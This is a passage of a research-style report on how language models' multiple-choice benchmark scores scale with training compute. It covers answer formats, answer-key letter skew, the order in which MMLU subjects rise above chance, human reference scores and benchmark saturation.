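| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Falcon-7B ranked the right answer first on four out of five ARC Easy questions but picked the right letter no more often than chance. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models scored 24% to 28% with letters and 31% to 50% without them. Strong models scored higher with letters, and Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with them and 69.0% without.

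The two OLMo-7B models are the most informative pair. They are the same size and their cloze scores on MMLU differ by only 2 points, but their letter scores differ by 26. The newer model's developers changed the training data and other parts of the recipe, and exam-like text in the data is one plausible cause of the gap. A model's size and cloze score are not enough to predict its letter score.

Gu and colleagues' evaluation standard, OLMES, uses the better of the two scores for each model. On MMLU, this removes the flat start of the curve for the models they tested, the weakest of which then scores 31.1%. But the resulting curve combines two different measurements, and its slope changes where it switches from one to the other. Published scores can also mix the two without disclosure. Meta and a public leaderboard both report a 25-shot ARC Challenge score for Llama 3 8B, but Meta's is 78.6%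 and the leaderboard's is 60.2%, because Meta used letters and the leaderboard used cloze.

Developers now use answer probabilities to compare training recipes on models too small to answer reliably by letter. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) tested evaluation choices on models with 2 billion parameters, early in pretraining and in several languages. Cloze was the most informative format, with a win rate of 76%, and lettered multiple choice was the least informative. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. It scored them by the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure falls smoothly as training compute grows, but it leaves out the wrong options, so it cannot show whether the model prefers the right one.

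Cloze scores also depend on more than knowledge. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models without worked examples. The average MMLU score was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the average was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. Most of these models could handle letters on MMLU, so an inability to match answers to letters cannot explain their poor letter scores on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze suits tasks that resemble ordinary text, while letters suit questions that require comparing options. Worked examples narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

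### How models bind letters

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that requires almost nothing except symbol binding. A prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model in the study could write the colour itself without error, so a model that fails the lettered version must be failing because of the format.

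Across checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, a later release in the same series as OLMo-7B-0424, accuracy on the test rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some of the checkpoints that did well on it still did poorly on harder exams. Symbol binding can thus appear quickly while knowledge is still accumulating.

To find where the binding happens, they used activation patching. They took a question the model answers correctly and made two versions, with the right option at A in one and at B in the other. While the model processed the first version, they replaced its internal state after one layer with the state from the second. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, replacing the state at layer 24 or later switched the answer from A to B. A single attention head (a part that copies information from earlier in the text) accounted for the effect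 at layer 24. Later layers mainly raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the model favoured A, B, C and D until layer 29, where it switched to the labels in the prompt.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal state at each position in the prompt. Right after the last option, the classifiers could already predict which option the model would choose, but they could predict its letter only near the place where the model gives its answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in order, the early state still predicted the position of the chosen option but no longer its letter. The models apparently choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

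A model that works in this order can settle on the right option and still give the wrong letter. This is only indirect evidence about the flat start, though, because Wong and colleagues studied two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, which can already answer lettered questions. A model at chance may fail at the lookup, or it may never compare the options at all. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports that GPT-2 had near-perfect accuracy on questions where the answer was A and near-zero accuracy on the rest, which would fit either explanation.

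### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They rescaled the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to 1, then scored each answer by the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct letter. They placed the start of the rise by eye at $10^{22.5}$ (about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$) FLOP.

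Below that point, the models' results on the easiest questions improved with compute and then got worse, while their results on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. These trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until results on the easiest questions started improving again and both groups improved together.

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a shortcut that leads to wrong answers. One question asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, compared with 29% for the option that would be right without the negation. Another wrong option also got 29%, which makes the example less clear. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

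Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty allows a simpler explanation. A question counts as easy if the models below the threshold gave its correct letter a high probability, and Wu and Lo then plot the trends of these same models. Suppose a model with no information about the answers puts 70% on one letter and 10% on each of the others. Its error is 0.09 on questions where the 70% letter happens to be correct, and 0.81 on the rest. If a larger model also has no information but gives every letter 25%, its error is 0.56 on all of them. Results have become worse on the "easy" questions and better on the "hard" ones, though neither model has any information about the answers. If the smallest models also spread their probability evenly, and only the models in between strongly favour one letter, this would produce both of Wu and Lo's curves.

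They give a similar example. Asked which of four things comes from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. The lower probability from the largest model probably doesn't mean it lacks this knowledge.

Chance does not explain everything, however. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with accuracy, scores on the hardest tenth of the questions stayed near zero. Thirty models guessing independently would still get about 12% on the tenth they did worst on, so the small models probably tended to choose the same wrong answers on some questions. The cause could be misleading options, as Wu and Lo argue, or a shared preference for certain letters. Wu and Lo found no such opposing trends on ARC or HellaSwag. But the evaluation software they used normally scores those two by answer text, and MMLU by letter, so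 the difference may come from the answer format.

They also used the pattern to forecast from models below the threshold. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions and averaged the two. This predicted the rise on MMLU, which an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models missed. However, they chose the curve shapes after seeing how the trends turned out, and one version failed on MMLU when they lowered the cut-off to $10^{22.3}$ FLOP. A forecaster who did not know where the rise begins could not rely on this method.

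### How much of the flat start is format

The answer format accounts for a growing share of the shortfall along the flat stretch. Gu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models have cloze scores on MMLU only 6 to 9 points above chance. These models lack most of the knowledge the exam tests, so perfect symbol binding probably could not raise their scores far. At the other end of the stretch, Falcon-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 have nearly the same cloze score (42.1% and 42.4%), but with letters Falcon-7B scores 28.0% and OLMo-7B-0424 scores 54.4%. If the two have about the same knowledge, up to 26 points of Falcon-7B's shortfall comes from the format. On an easy exam such as ARC Easy, the format accounts for almost the whole flat start.

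Very small models score near 25% on MMLU because they lack the knowledge. Models that have learned some of the answers still score near 25% because they can't yet match an answer to its letter. Once they learn to, their scores climb quickly because they get credit for what they already knew. The later climb from about 50% to 80% comes mostly from better knowledge and reasoning, since these models can already match answers to letters.

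This split is uncertain because cloze scores understate what strong models know. They may also overstate what weak models know, because some correct answers are easy to spot from their wording. Lee and colleagues cite several experiments in which models scored misleadingly well with part or all of the question removed.

Snell and colleagues finetuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints on MMLU's test questions. Thousands of lettered examples should teach the format to any model capable of learning it, but the weakest checkpoints' scores still formed a flat stretch afterwards. Either these checkpoints knew too little to score higher, or they were too weak to learn symbol binding even from direct practice.

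It is also unclear what determines when a model learns to match answers to their letters. OLMo-7B-0424 started learning this after 400 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 1B had not started after 4 trillion. The first OLMo-7B, which has as many parameters as OLMo-7B-0424, scored 28.3% at the end of training.

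## The order in which subjects rise above chance

Every MMLU question is answered with a letter, so a model that learns to use the letters should start to score above chance in any subject it knows something about. Its scores can still vary widely by subject, as with Chinchilla 70B, which got 92% on US foreign policy and 31% on abstract algebra. Most of the evidence on which subjects rise first dates from 2022, when researchers had only a few model sizes to compare.

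### The 2022 list

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* groups MMLU subjects by the smallest Chinchilla model that scored well above chance on them. It lists seven subjects under the 7-billion-parameter model: anatomy, professional medicine, and the high school courses in statistics, psychology, macroeconomics, microeconomics, and government and politics. It lists another 44 under the 70-billion-parameter model, including international law, marketing, philosophy, college physics and formal logic. It omits six of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college mathematics, high school mathematics, college chemistry, college computer science and global facts.

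The six are an odd group. Chinchilla 70B scored 31% or 32% on the three mathematics subjects, close to chance, but 51% on both college chemistry and college computer science. It also scored 39% on global facts, which Wei left out, and 33% on formal logic, which he included. The counts also vary, as Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper lists 30 emergent MMLU topics for Chinchilla 70B, not 44.

Averages over groups of subjects are more reliable than scores on single subjects. Wei and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models scored around 25%, the chance level, in all four MMLU categories (humanities, social science, STEM and other). Between those models and the largest ones, scores rose most in social science and humanities and least in STEM.

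Hoffmann and colleagues published subject scores for Chinchilla 70B but not for the smaller Chinchilla models, so the gains below are for Gopher and come from *Scaling Language Models*.

| Subject | Gopher 7.1B | Gopher 280B | Gain (points) | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 27.4% | 83.3% | 55.9 | 89.7% |
| World religions | 30.4% | 84.2% | 53.8 | 87.7% |
| High school US history | 27.9% | 78.9% | 51.0 | 83.3% |
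| High school psychology | 31.4% | 81.8% | 50.4 | 86.6% |
| College biology | 27.1% | 70.8% | 43.7 | 79.9% |
| Professional law | 28.5% | 44.5% | 16.0 | 56.5% |
| College physics | 20.6% | 34.3% | 13.7 | 46.1% |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.2% | 33.6% | 7.4 | 41.5% |
| Global facts | 31.0% | 38.0% | 7.0 | 39.0% |
| High school statistics | 47.2% | 50.0% | 2.8 | 58.8% |
| High school mathematics | 23.0% | 23.7% | 0.7 | 31.9% |
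| Abstract algebra | 28.0% | 25.0% | −3.0 | 31.0% |

Gains varied widely within both the STEM and non-STEM categories. Biology, a STEM subject, rose almost as much as history, while professional law, formal logic and moral scenarios, all outside STEM, each gained less than 18 points. *Scaling Language Models* reports that scale seems to hurt performance on abstract algebra and high school mathematics, but a 3-point drop on the 100 algebra questions is less than one standard error, and both models were probably guessing.

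### Answer keys and the seven early subjects

The seven subjects in Wei's first group need checking, because if one letter is correct more often than the others, a small model can score above 25% just by favouring that letter. *When Benchmarks are Targets* counts how often each letter is correct in each subject. The table lists those counts next to the scores of Gopher 7.1B, used here in place of the Chinchilla model of the same size.

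| Subject | Questions | Most common correct letter | Gopher 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school statistics | 216 | D, 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | D, 44.9% | 39.7% |
| High school government and politics | 193 | D, 36.8% | 38.9% |
| High school macroeconomics | 390 | D, 36.4% | 27.7% |
| High school microeconomics | 238 | D, 34.9% | 23.9% |
| High school psychology | 545 | D, 34.9% | 31.4% |
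| Anatomy | 135 | C, 33.3% | 36.3% |

Five of these scores are at least three standard errors above 25%, which would rule out luck if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. The two economics scores are consistent with guessing. Always giving the most common letter would match or beat Gopher 7.1B on five of the seven subjects, and on the other two Gopher got only four more questions right. Its statistics score is exactly what a model would get by answering D every time.

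*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) also lists the answer letters for the five worked examples in the standard prompt. In high school statistics and professional medicine, four of the five answers are D. No other subject has as many Ds, and Gopher 7.1B scored highest on these two. The example letters can change a small model's score. When the researchers made all five example answers A, Llama 2 7B scored 22% on three test subjects, and when they made all five D, it scored 34%.

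The seven subjects in Wei's early group therefore seem to have risen above chance early mostly because of their answer keys. In 18 of the 57 subjects, one letter is correct at least a third of the time, and all seven early subjects are among those 18. The probability of this happening with seven subjects picked at random is less than one in a thousand. Chinchilla 7B may have known some politics or anatomy, but these scores can't show it. Testing it with the options shuffled so that each letter is correct equally often would show whether it did.

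The skew in answer letters also weakens the case that the small Gopher models had started to learn. Answering every question with its subject's most common letter would score 30.9% on the whole exam, higher than Gopher 7.1B's 29.5%. A model could not know those letters in advance, though the worked examples would sometimes give clues to them.

### How fine an order the data allow

Apart from the early group, nearly every subject that rose above chance did so within the 66-fold compute gap between Chinchilla 7B and Chinchilla 70B. Two model sizes are too few to establish the order in which 44 subjects rose, but the 70B scores give a rough ranking if each subject follows the same kind of curve. With the slope of 1.6 that fits Gopher's average score and a ceiling of 100%, world religions (84.2%) would need about 30 times less compute than professional law (44.5%) to reach the same score. The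 difference would be smaller if individual subjects had steeper curves.

The bottom of the ranking is quite stable. Although Gopher 280B and Chinchilla 70B differ in size and amount of training text, they share nine of their ten weakest subjects: the four mathematics subjects, high school physics, formal logic, moral scenarios, machine learning and global facts. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 subjects and tied on two. It did worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios), but both models scored 43% or less on each of these, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

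A better design is to train models of many sizes on identical text. *Neurograf v1* (2026) does this for Romanian, with models from 160 million to 6 billion parameters and a quiz covering twelve topics. Overall accuracy rose 29.1 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but the slope varied by topic, even among topics that mainly test recall.

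### Why some subjects lag

The simplest explanation is that models first learn the facts that appear often in their training text. Gopher's results on TriviaQA, a trivia test with written answers, support this. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, six models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters scored 1%, 4%, 9%, 19%, 36% and 57%. Factual knowledge was already growing at sizes where MMLU scores were flat, so scores in subjects that mostly test facts would rise quickly once a model could use the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

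*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) sorts MMLU's subjects into 34 that depend on knowledge and 22 that depend on reasoning (formal logic is in neither list). Averaged over those lists, Gopher's scores rise from 31% to 71% on the knowledge subjects and from 29% to 46% on the reasoning subjects. Scores on global facts, a knowledge subject, hardly rose, probably because many of the answers are specific statistics, such as survey percentages, that appear in few documents. Virology scores were also poor, but more than half of the virology questions that experts checked have errors.

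A model's loss on a field's text is a poor predictor of its exam score in that field. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on 19 kinds of text. Court documents had the second-lowest loss, after program code, but Chinchilla scored only 56.5% on professional law. The loss may be low because legal text is repetitive.

The number of reasoning steps explains more of the order, since a model that has to get every step right gains little until it is good at each one. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, and guesses among four options if it gets any step wrong, it scores 70% on one-step questions and 31% on five-step ones. At 90% per step, the scores are 92.5% and 69%. In moral scenarios, for example, each question describes two actions and asks whether each is wrong, with the four combinations as options. A model that judges each action correctly 60% of the time gets both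 right 36% of the time, which is close to Chinchilla 70B's score of 36.5%.

Wei and colleagues suggest that questions with many sequential steps may need a deeper network, because a transformer that must answer immediately has to fit all the steps into one pass through its layers. But their count of BIG-Bench tasks gives this only mixed support. Tasks labelled as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent, and a fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were. Tasks labelled "multi-step" were often flat, with no model above chance, and *Scaling Language Models* also found that size made little difference on that kind of task.

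The effect of calculation is hard to separate from the number of steps, since most calculations have several. But a subject's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Chinchilla scored 41.5% on elementary mathematics and 75.4% on professional medicine. If the obstacle is calculating without writing out the steps, letting a model write them out should raise scores in physics far more than in philosophy. A clean comparison is hard to make because models often reason even when told not to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer without reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable, but the models often wrote some reasoning anyway.

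Tempting wrong options may also affect the order. A model gets a question right only if it ranks the correct option above a few specific wrong ones, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified as a main reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. On a marketing question, a model with a vague sense of the topic can often rule out two options. Vague knowledge helps less on a physics question, which may offer four plausible numbers, some of them the results of common mistakes, or on a professional law question, where every option can sound like sound legal reasoning. This plausibly explains why law lags, but there is less evidence for it than for the effect of reasoning steps.

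*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked how the four OLMo 2 models compared two entities during training. The models first favoured the more frequently mentioned entity, then chose by position in the prompt. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never got past the position shortcut. The 13-billion model learned the real comparison after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion, at nearly the same compute of roughly $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The paper attributes the delay to the rarity of such comparisons in ordinary text and the limited capacity of small models. Exam subjects that need such comparisons could rise above chance late for the same reasons.

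### Subject strengths since 2024

Mathematics and physics no longer lag. The change had begun by 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reproduces MMLU-Pro scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's 2024 model. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering and scored 72.8% on mathematics and 70.4% on physics, both above its overall score of 69.0%. It scored higher on psychology (77.2%) but much lower on law (50.8%) and engineering (48.7%).

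*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) tested two models before and after extra pretraining on laboratory protocols, and the reversal is clear in their subject scores on MMLU itself.

| Subject | Chinchilla 70B (2022) | Models tested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| College physics | 46.1% | 94–95% |
| Conceptual physics | 67.2% | 88–94% |
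| College mathematics | 32.0% | 77–90% |
| College chemistry | 51.0% | 63–71% |
| Global facts | 39.0% | about 40–57% |

Wei's list left out college mathematics, where scores rose by at least 45 points. It also left out global facts, where scores hardly changed in some of the tests because written reasoning cannot recover a statistic that the model never learned.

Models now score highest on physics in GPQA Diamond. A leaderboard from the AI company Interfaze puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 93% on physics, 89% on chemistry and 80% on biology, and Gemini 3 Flash at 96%, 85% and 73%. Interfaze ranks its own product first, so it is not a neutral source, but the order of the fields is the same for all of these models. Physics scores are only modestly higher than chemistry scores, and the Diamond set has only 19 biology questions, so a model's biology score has a standard error of about 9 points.

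The evidence of weakness is stronger for law than for global facts. Law lagged other subjects for Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU, and in 2024 it was still near the bottom for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMLU-Pro, even though that model wrote out its reasoning. MMLU has 1,534 questions on professional law, more than on any other subject, so sampling error can't explain the weakness, and a model that does badly on them loses a noticeable amount overall. Global facts has only 100 questions, and a model can get half of them wrong and lose less than 0.4 points on the whole exam, so an average above 90% gives almost no information about its score on that subject.

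## How much compute separates guessing, average and expert scores

Chinchilla's 56.5% on professional law is hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same questions. Researchers usually compare models with guessing, an average person and an expert. To place the last two on the compute axis, they need human scores for each exam, but the published scores come from very different groups of people.

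### Who the people were

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores for MMLU. The lower one, 34.5%, comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who do small online tasks for pay and had no special training in the subjects. Corrected for guessing, that score means they knew about 13% of the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the upper score, 89.8%, without using results from anyone who sat MMLU. They took the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they had no figure. The score represents a different specialist in each subject, and probably no single person could match it. Someone who scored 90% in ten of the 57 subjects and 34.5% in the other 47 would average about 44%, the same as the largest GPT-3.

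*All evaluations*, a list of the tests that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs, reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% on the Diamond subset of GPQA and that skilled non-experts who could search the web scored 34%. These figures more likely describe a larger set of GPQA questions. According to Vals AI, a question entered Diamond only if the expert validators got it right and at most one of three non-experts did. Those non-experts therefore cannot have averaged more than 33.3% on Diamond, and the experts should have scored much higher than 65%.

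The usual expert figure for Diamond is a little higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7%, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives about 70%.

In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) used exams that people take, including the SAT, the US law school admission test (LSAT) and the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. For each exam, they estimated the scores of the median candidate and the top 1% on a 100-point scale.

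| Exam | Lower human score | Upper human score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowd workers) | about 89.8% (95th percentile, partly guessed) |
| GPQA | 34% (skilled non-experts with web access) | 65–70% (experts in the field) |
| LSAT | 56% (median candidate) | 91% (top 1%) |
| SAT | 66% (median candidate) | 94% (top 1%) |
| Gaokao, by subject | 64–73% (median candidate) | 85–96% (top 1%) |

The SAT figures appear to be total scores divided by the maximum of 1,600. SAT scores start at 400, so a candidate with no right answers would still get 25%, whereas a model's score is its share of right answers. Zhong and colleagues also removed every question that needs a human grader, so the model scores cover only part of each exam.

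"Average" refers to a different group in each row. The crowd workers had not studied for MMLU. The LSAT median comes from about 170,000 people a year who want to go to law school, most of whom have presumably prepared. Brazil's ENEM exam has a much broader group of candidates, more than 4 million in 2024. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), all 20 models tested beat the average ENEM candidate in languages, humanities and natural sciences, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below the average in mathematics.

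A model can score above average on one part of an exam and below average on another. GPT-4 scored 80.6% on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions and 85.9% on reading comprehension, but only 35.2% on analytical reasoning, where the median candidate scores 56%.

Romero and colleagues want to replace these separate groups with one reference, the population of the world. If a share $p$ of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

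$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With $B = 10$, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the scale is based on real results, such as those of the PISA school tests, which a language model adjusts for differences in age, education and so on. The scale is therefore only as reliable as the language model's estimates for people who never sat the tests. By this measure, current models are stronger in knowledge than in other abilities relative to people, so an exam that mostly tests recall will make a model look closer to an expert than it is on other tasks.

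### The human range on MMLU, 2020 to 2023

Across six models, MMLU scores rose from guessing to nearly the expert level in under three years. The compute figures in the table come from Wei and colleagues, except GPT-4's, which is a common outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the figure. Google reported the PaLM score, and OpenAI reported the GPT-4 score.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
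|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5.6 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 86.4% |

None of these models scored close to the crowd workers' 34.5%, so the compute needed to match them has to be estimated from fitted curves. The sigmoid fitted to the GPT-3 scores reaches 34.5% at about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and the less steep one fitted to Gopher's scores reaches it at about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Neither curve ever reaches chance exactly, but if 27%, about five standard errors above guessing, is taken as the point where scores leave chance, the GPT-3 curve gets there at $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and the Gopher curve at $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Going from chance to the crowd workers' score then takes 0.6 orders of magnitude more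 compute on the GPT-3 curve and 1.0 on the Gopher curve.

GPT-4 scored 3.4 points below the expert score of 89.8%, so estimating the compute needed for an expert score takes a short extrapolation. Between PaLM and GPT-4, the score rose by 19 points per order of magnitude of training compute. Extending that trend in a straight line gives $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and a sigmoid through the same two models with a ceiling of 96% gives $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is wrong by a factor of two, both results move by 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude.

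Reaching the expert score therefore took roughly 200 to 1,000 times as much compute as reaching the crowd workers' score, or 2.3 to 3.0 orders of magnitude more. This estimate applies to the training recipes of 2020 to 2023, and it is rough because the recipes changed during that period. PaLM is the clearest example, since it scored 69.3%, about ten points below the 79% predicted by the Gopher curve. Google trained its 540 billion parameters on only 780 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives PaLM a loss of 1.92, barely better than Chinchilla's 1.94, although PaLM used 4.5 times the compute, and the two models' scores are similarly close. If Google had split the same compute better between parameters and tokens, PaLM would probably have scored well above 69.3%, and models might have reached the expert score with less compute than the table implies.

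The gap between average and expert scores depends even more on who counts as "average" than on which curve is used. On the Gopher curve, the crowd workers and the experts are 2.4 orders of magnitude of training compute apart. If the lower mark were 56%, the score of the median LSAT candidate, the gap would shrink to 1.4. Claims about how quickly models cross the human range therefore mean little unless the people at both ends are specified.

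The range between average and expert LSAT candidates looks narrow. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile of candidates and GPT-4, one model generation later, at about the 88th, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in *Brain in a Vat* (2023). OpenAI did not publish the compute used for either model, so the size of the increase between them is not publicly known.

### From compute to years

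The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a developer at the frontier would take 10 to 18 months to get from chance to the crowd workers' score, and another 3.3 to 4.3 years to reach the expert score. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the growth rate, which widens the second range to three to five years.

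The history agrees fairly well. GPT-3 was already nine points above the crowd workers in 2020. GPT-4 came within 3.4 points of the experts in March 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% that December, with many written attempts at each question. (The dates and scores are in CodeSOTA (2026), a site that collects results measured under different conditions, so small differences between its entries mean little.)

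The next such range could take longer to cross. Part of the growth in compute has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year according to Epoch AI. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to hit that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and 2.3 to 3.0 orders of magnitude would take four to five and a half years. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips at once. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

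### How far the curve has moved since 2024

The same calculation with newer models shows how much improved training recipes have helped. A better recipe moves the curve to the left, so a given score takes less compute, but it does not by itself change the distance between an average score and an expert one. A report that a small new model has matched a large old one is easy to mistake for evidence that this distance has shrunk.

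The table compares three open-weight base models from 2024 with the older models above. Gu and colleagues measured the scores with lettered options. The compute is $6ND$, with about 2 trillion training tokens for OLMo-7B-0424 and 15 trillion for the two Llama 3 models. The last column gives Chinchilla's compute for Llama 3 8B, which scores a point lower than Chinchilla, and values interpolated between neighbouring models for the other two.

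| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Compute of older models with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 8 × 10²² | 54.4% | about 4.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | about 9 × 10²⁴ |

OLMo-7B-0424 needed about a fifth of the older models' compute. Its letter score rose above chance at about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so it must have passed the crowd workers' 34.5% between that point and $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, probably near $3 \times 10^{22}$. That is lower than both estimates for the older models, but only slightly if the Gopher curve is the right comparison.

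Llama 3 8B, released two years after Chinchilla, used slightly more training compute and scored a point lower. It has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the amount that minimises loss for a fixed training budget. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, its loss would be 1.95, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. The smaller model got nearly the same score, but with no gain in training compute efficiency.

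Even the largest of these shifts, about fivefold or 0.7 orders of magnitude, is much smaller than the 2.3 to 3.0 orders of magnitude between the crowd workers and the experts. The evidence comes from only three models, none of them within ten points of the 89.8% expert score, so any estimate of how far the expert crossing has moved is still mostly a guess.

Small models have improved faster than this over a longer period, but much of the gain again comes from extra training compute that parameter counts don't reflect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models improved from about 15% on MMLU-Pro in 2022 to about 52% in 2026. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 50 times as much. Zhang and colleagues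 find that, at a given training compute, the best scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA have been fairly stable from one generation of open-weight models to the next. They estimate that models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP can reach 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA, which is between the scores of GPQA's non-experts and experts.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have nevertheless scored far higher than that on GPQA. In Vals AI's results, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond without reasoning, which is below the expert level, and 85.4% with reasoning, which is above it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 88.9%. Its total training compute isn't public, but if Alibaba trained its 27 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4.

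The testers' settings can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond in December 2025, in a run that took about two minutes, whereas Vals AI reports 86.6% for the same model. The first score is slightly below a human expert score of 69.7%, and the second is far above it. A single pretraining compute figure for "expert level on GPQA" therefore no longer makes much sense, although one for MMLU roughly did before 2023.

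### Exams that still separate the leading models

MMLU scores no longer distinguish leading models. The best score listed on CodeSOTA rose only from 90% in December 2023 to 92.4% in February 2026, while training compute growing at its usual rate would have increased more than thirtyfold. Faulty questions limit scores to about 95% to 97%, leaving only a few points to gain. MMLU-Pro remained useful a little longer, until Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1%.

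GPQA Diamond also no longer separates the best models reliably. The top twenty on Vals AI's list score between 91.7% and 95.5%. With 198 questions, a score of 93% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the models' mistakes are independent. First and twentieth place are therefore less than two standard errors apart. A developer could use ten times the compute and see no reliable change in the ranking, which is a good reason for Vals AI to have stopped running the test.

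Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still had room to rise at the end of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models had gained 30 points on it in a year, and that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%, with tools, in November 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

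The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in Artificial Analysis's tests that October. The standard error at that score is 1.5 points, so two models that differ by five or six points probably differ in ability. This exam has no equivalent of MMLU's crowd workers, and a specialist could expect to answer only the questions in or near their own field, so "average" and "expert" would be even harder to define than on MMLU.

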